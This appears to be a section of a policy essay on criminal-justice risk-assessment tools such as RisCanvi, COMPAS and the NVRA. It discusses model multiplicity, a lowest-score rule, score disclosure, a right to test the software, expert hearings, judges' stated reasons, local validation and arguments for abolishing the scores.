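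The usual objection to simple models is that they predict less well. *Compounding Injustice* (2020) notes that analysts who care about transparency might give up some predictive power. The best recent test is *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), which studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used since 2009. Its scores inform decisions on parole and prison conditions.

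The two researchers used records of 17,542 releases to build point scales with whole-number weights. They compared these with RisCanvi and with a complex machine-learning model that an outside audit had recommended to replace it. They tested how well each predicted which of 1,881 people released in 2019 would return to prison for a new crime within five years. Their measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders labelled correctly, so labelling everyone low risk would score only 50 percent. The point scales scored 70.0 percent, the complex model 70.7 and RisCanvi 55.3.

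Catalonia could score prisoners on a scale they could add up themselves and lose almost no accuracy. This may not hold in every US court, but Virginia's records suggest something similar, since a random forest there barely outperformed the NVRA.

Another worry about publishing a scale is that people will manipulate their scores. This isn't realistic for most of the facts these tools use, because nobody can change their age or past convictions. It is easier to give misleading answers about jobs, friends and drug use, so a court that publishes its weights has a reason to rely on records, as the PSA does.

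Publishing a scale also doesn't get people to read it, as Virginia has found. A published scale is exactly what one Pennsylvania judge requested by saying "Show me the math", but it doesn't address the objection of judges who think a formula shouldn't be used at all.

### When equally accurate tools disagree

Researchers can usually build many risk scales that are about equally accurate but may label the same person differently. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. It matters for a right to challenge because a defendant may have a high score only because the state picked one of these scales over another.

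How often this happens depends on whether the scales are wrong about the same people. Suppose three scales each mislabel two of the same ten people. If all three are wrong about the same two, they agree about everyone. If each is wrong about a different pair, any two scales agree about only six of the ten, though all three are equally accurate.

Singh and Castillo built 78 point scales that had nearly the same accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. The weights varied a lot, but all 78 gave the same label to nearly 70 percent of the people in the test, and any two scales agreed about 91 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about people close to the cut-off. Earlier studies of other data, including the COMPAS file, often found much more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suspect that one reason their scales agreed more is that they imposed extra conditions, such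 as never letting progress in rehabilitation raise a score.

For the remaining 30 percent, they propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the scales produces, following the legal principle that doubt should be resolved in favour of the accused. They also call this rule a "built-in appeal", because prisoners rarely know that another valid scale would have rated them lower, and the rule gives them the lower score that a successful objection would have won.

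The table applies the published error rates to 1,000 released people, of whom 290 reoffend, as in the 2019 group.

| Method | Wrongly labelled as reoffenders | Reoffenders missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RisCanvi, as now used | 37 | 244 |
| Complex machine-learning model | 331 | 35 |
| One point scale | 305 | 49 |
| Lowest score from 78 point scales | 197 | 90 |

The lowest-score rule wrongly labels 108 fewer people than a single point scale does, but it misses 41 more reoffenders. Many people would accept that trade if the label means two more years in prison, though the rule could do harm if the label means a place in a treatment programme. Singh and Castillo defend the rule only for punitive uses.

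The rule may also look better than it is. For the most recent years of training data, the researchers could include people who had already reoffended, but not those who still might, which skewed the scales towards high scores. Any method that lowers scores would correct some of that skew, and a higher cut-off on one scale might have had much of the same effect. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the skew, but point out that any tool trained on recent releases will have it.

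Owen's corrected total of nine is the highest score in the low category. An equally accurate scale might give him one more point for being on probation and put him back in the higher category. Under the lowest-score rule he stays in the low one, and his attorney doesn't have to know that the other scale exists. But the rule wouldn't have revealed the wrong felony conviction, because every scale would have counted it.

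Nobody has tried the rule on real decisions, and Singh and Castillo say someone should first test whether prison staff make better decisions with it. Judges who think scores are too low for people caught with dangerous weapons would probably like it least. Singh and Castillo also cite press reports that prosecutors in Catalonia have opposed parole by quoting a high RisCanvi score that prison staff had already lowered, with reasons. Any corrected report therefore has to replace the original, or Owen's 12 points could be used against him again.

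### Telling people, and letting them test

A plain statement of the score would cost the least of these reforms. Judges tend to prefer categories, according to Garrett and Monahan's review of the research, but a category alone doesn't give them the odds. The statement should therefore include both a category and a frequency. The statement for Owen's first score could read: "Higher risk. Of every 100 people in this category, 38 had a new felony conviction within three years and 62 did not."

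Some people fear that a neat explanation will make a weak tool look trustworthy. The New York Review of Books describes a former judge's view that good software could in theory help judges with predictions, but that current tools give only an illusion of accuracy and fairness. No experiment has tested directly whether an explanation adds to that illusion. The risk seems greatest when an explanation lists factors but gives no error rate, because the list makes the score look reasoned. The 62 in Owen's statement counters that impression.

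A different complaint is that explanations don't help people win. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) covers 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in 19 countries, on subjects from hiring to sentencing. People who got evidence about how the system had treated them won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while people who got none won one of 11. Among those who got evidence, a good explanation made no difference. People lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no evidence.

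We can't conclude from these numbers that evidence wins cases. Stewart, who did the coding alone, says the gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and which ones lawyers take. For example, government agencies and large public interest groups got evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases, and they would probably have won many of them anyway. The four cases with a detailed explanation and no evidence are suggestive, but that is a very small sample.

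Stewart proposes a right to test the system without the owner revealing its formula. Anyone who gets an adverse decision could ask within 30 days for access to the version of the software used in their case, enter changed facts up to 50 times, and see how the score changes. If a change that shouldn't matter moves the result across a cut-off, the organisation would have to justify it.

This adds nothing for a published point scale, because Owen's attorney can do the sum on paper, but it could help a great deal with COMPAS. New York's parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez partly because of a disputed answer to question 19. He would have needed one query, with that answer changed from yes to no and the others left the same. Instead, he compared his report with those of other prisoners. Washington Monthly reported that he found some men with recent violence on their records who had low misconduct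 scores because their evaluators had ticked "no". He still couldn't work out his own correct score from this.

Stewart expects the objection that people will use the tests to learn how to beat the system, and answers that 50 queries are too few to reveal how it works. That is probably right for a questionnaire with up to 137 items. The software's owner is more likely to cheat, by programming it to behave better during tests, as carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes that regulators run their own unannounced tests. The 30-day period would also have to be shorter, since a sentencing hearing may come sooner.

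*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reports a broader objection from philosophers, that a right to explanation holds algorithms to a stricter standard than other decision-makers. The objection has some merit, since no one can rerun a judge with one fact changed, and the magistrates in Harris County often disagreed about similar cases. But a score is easy to test this way, and the state applies the same one to thousands of people, so it seems odd to leave it untested because judges can't be tested the same way.

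### Experts and the cost of a hearing

Owen would need an expert to pursue his second complaint, about the points for his age. Few overloaded public defenders will ask for one if, as Justice Appel warned, the client may have to wait in jail for it. Garrett and Monahan list counsel among the things a fair process needs, and criticise the First Step Act for including too little about lawyers for people who can't afford one. But a lawyer can't do much with validation data without a statistician.

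Challenging each tool once would cost less than challenging it in every case. A state could pay for one full hearing on the NVRA, for example, with experts on both sides and a written ruling on what the tool can support. Attorneys in later cases would cite the ruling and dispute only the facts about their own clients. But a badly argued first case could harm later defendants, so the state's appellate defenders should bring it, rather than whichever attorney objects first.

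This proposal most directly addresses the concerns attorneys raised. Many attorneys in Virginia thought the tool no better than their own intuition, and a proper hearing would either support that view or change their minds. The proposal offers the least to judges who find scores unhelpful. Nobody has measured how expert help affects sentencing outcomes.

### Reasons from the judge

Garrett and Monahan would ask a judge who disregards a low-risk rating to state a convincing reason on the record. To save time, they suggest adding a menu of reasons to the software that Virginia already uses for its sentencing forms. A judge could select, for example, that they believe the offender's risk is higher than the tool indicates, that there is no suitable local programme, or that the offender seems unlikely to respond to treatment. The state's sentencing commission could then review the answers.

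The menu would distinguish refusals caused by distrust of the score from those caused by a lack of treatment places, which the sentencing data can't do now. If half of Virginia's refusals were due to a lack of programmes, the state would know to fund programmes before explanations of scores. Garrett and Monahan mention one way to fund the programmes, which is to let counties keep part of what the state saves when they send fewer people to prison.

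Choosing a reason from a menu takes seconds, which should address the Virginia judges' objection that written reasons take too much time. But a menu also makes it easier to give an empty reason, which some Kentucky judges did even without a menu. Appeal courts may not help either. A federal judge found that Harris County's bail judges departed from release recommendations as much as 66 percent of the time, but the appeal court still declined to make them write 50,000 opinions a year.

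Judges should also have to explain decisions that follow the score, not only those that depart from it. If only departures need a reason, following the score is easier, and Kentucky's bail data suggest that judges already value a recommendation partly because it protects them from blame. A judge who imprisons someone because of a high score owes that person an explanation at least as much as a judge who ignores a low score does. Giving judges feedback also has a risk, because comparing override rates would make judges in counties without treatment places look stubborn.

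### Local validation and outside audits

Under Garrett and Monahan's plan for regulating the tools, a public body rather than a vendor would decide, before any defendant appears, which outcome to predict and where to set the cut-offs. The state would then publish the tool, revalidate it at reasonable intervals, and give independent researchers the data on how judges use it.

The federal prison system has tried some of these proposals. The First Step Act made the government publish its risk tool, PATTERN, put outside scientists on a review committee and ordered an audit every two years. The Justice Department did not release the data it used to design the tool, though, so outsiders could see the weights but not check them.

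Small counties have too few past cases to estimate reoffending rates precisely, and no statute can fix that. Suppose 50 past defendants in a rural county had the same score as Owen and 40 percent of them reoffended. The margin of error would be about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 54 percent. Such a county would do better to pool its cases with those of similar counties and print the range.

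Audits that use rearrest as the outcome can also mislead, because arrest data carry the bias that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe. Partly for this reason, Singh and Castillo used a return to prison for a new crime as their outcome. To identify these returns, they had to turn Catalan sentencing law into a set of rules and check the results with justice officials until the labels matched, which is more work than most US agencies put into defining an outcome.

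Judges in several studies asked for local results, and validation is the only proposal here that would supply them. It is also the only one that addresses calibration, the most important gap in the published evidence on sentencing tools.

### The case for getting rid of the scores

None of these rights would satisfy people who object to the prediction itself. Garrett and Monahan quote a 2019 statement in which 27 scholars concluded that the technical problems with pretrial tools "cannot be resolved" and recommended other reforms. Other researchers strongly disputed the statement. *Fairness Deconstructed* (2021) also takes an abolitionist view of bail algorithms, arguing that data scientists should study how the justice system criminalises minorities instead of scoring the people it arrests.

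Transparency does not answer these critics' objections. Owen's corrected sheet may be accurate in every line and still reflect where the police patrol. Chelsea Barabas and colleagues add, in *Interventions over Predictions* (2017), that a forecast gives little guidance on how to lower anyone's risk. Strict believers in deserved punishment object as much to a published score as to a secret one because, as *Forks Over Knives* (2020) explains, they think people should lose their liberty only for something they have done, not for something they are likely to do.

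The last argument, from desert, is the hardest to answer because no improvement to the tool would address it. But it also applies to a judge's own hunch about who will reoffend. Without the score, judges would still have their hunches, which may well be a worse guide, as they were for most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied. A state that accepted the argument would have to forbid judges to consider risk at all, which is a much larger change than removing the score from the file.

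Disclosure is also useful to people who want risk scores abolished, because critics have much less evidence against a secret tool. Pennsylvania's commission dropped its violence scale after outside auditors had examined the draft tool.

*A Line in the Sand*, a policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney that followed a December 2024 meeting of reformers and technology companies, instead proposes a moratorium on any AI in criminal justice that affects people's liberty. It also proposes compulsory testing of other AI before use and a standards body with some power. A moratorium on "AI" might miss most of the tools courts use, such as the NVRA, which a probation officer can fill in by hand.

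Another suggestion is to give courts a tool that estimates the danger prison poses to a particular defendant, including the risk of reoffending or dying. Defence attorneys would welcome this estimate in the pre-sentence report, and prosecutors would presumably ask to see how the tool weights each factor.
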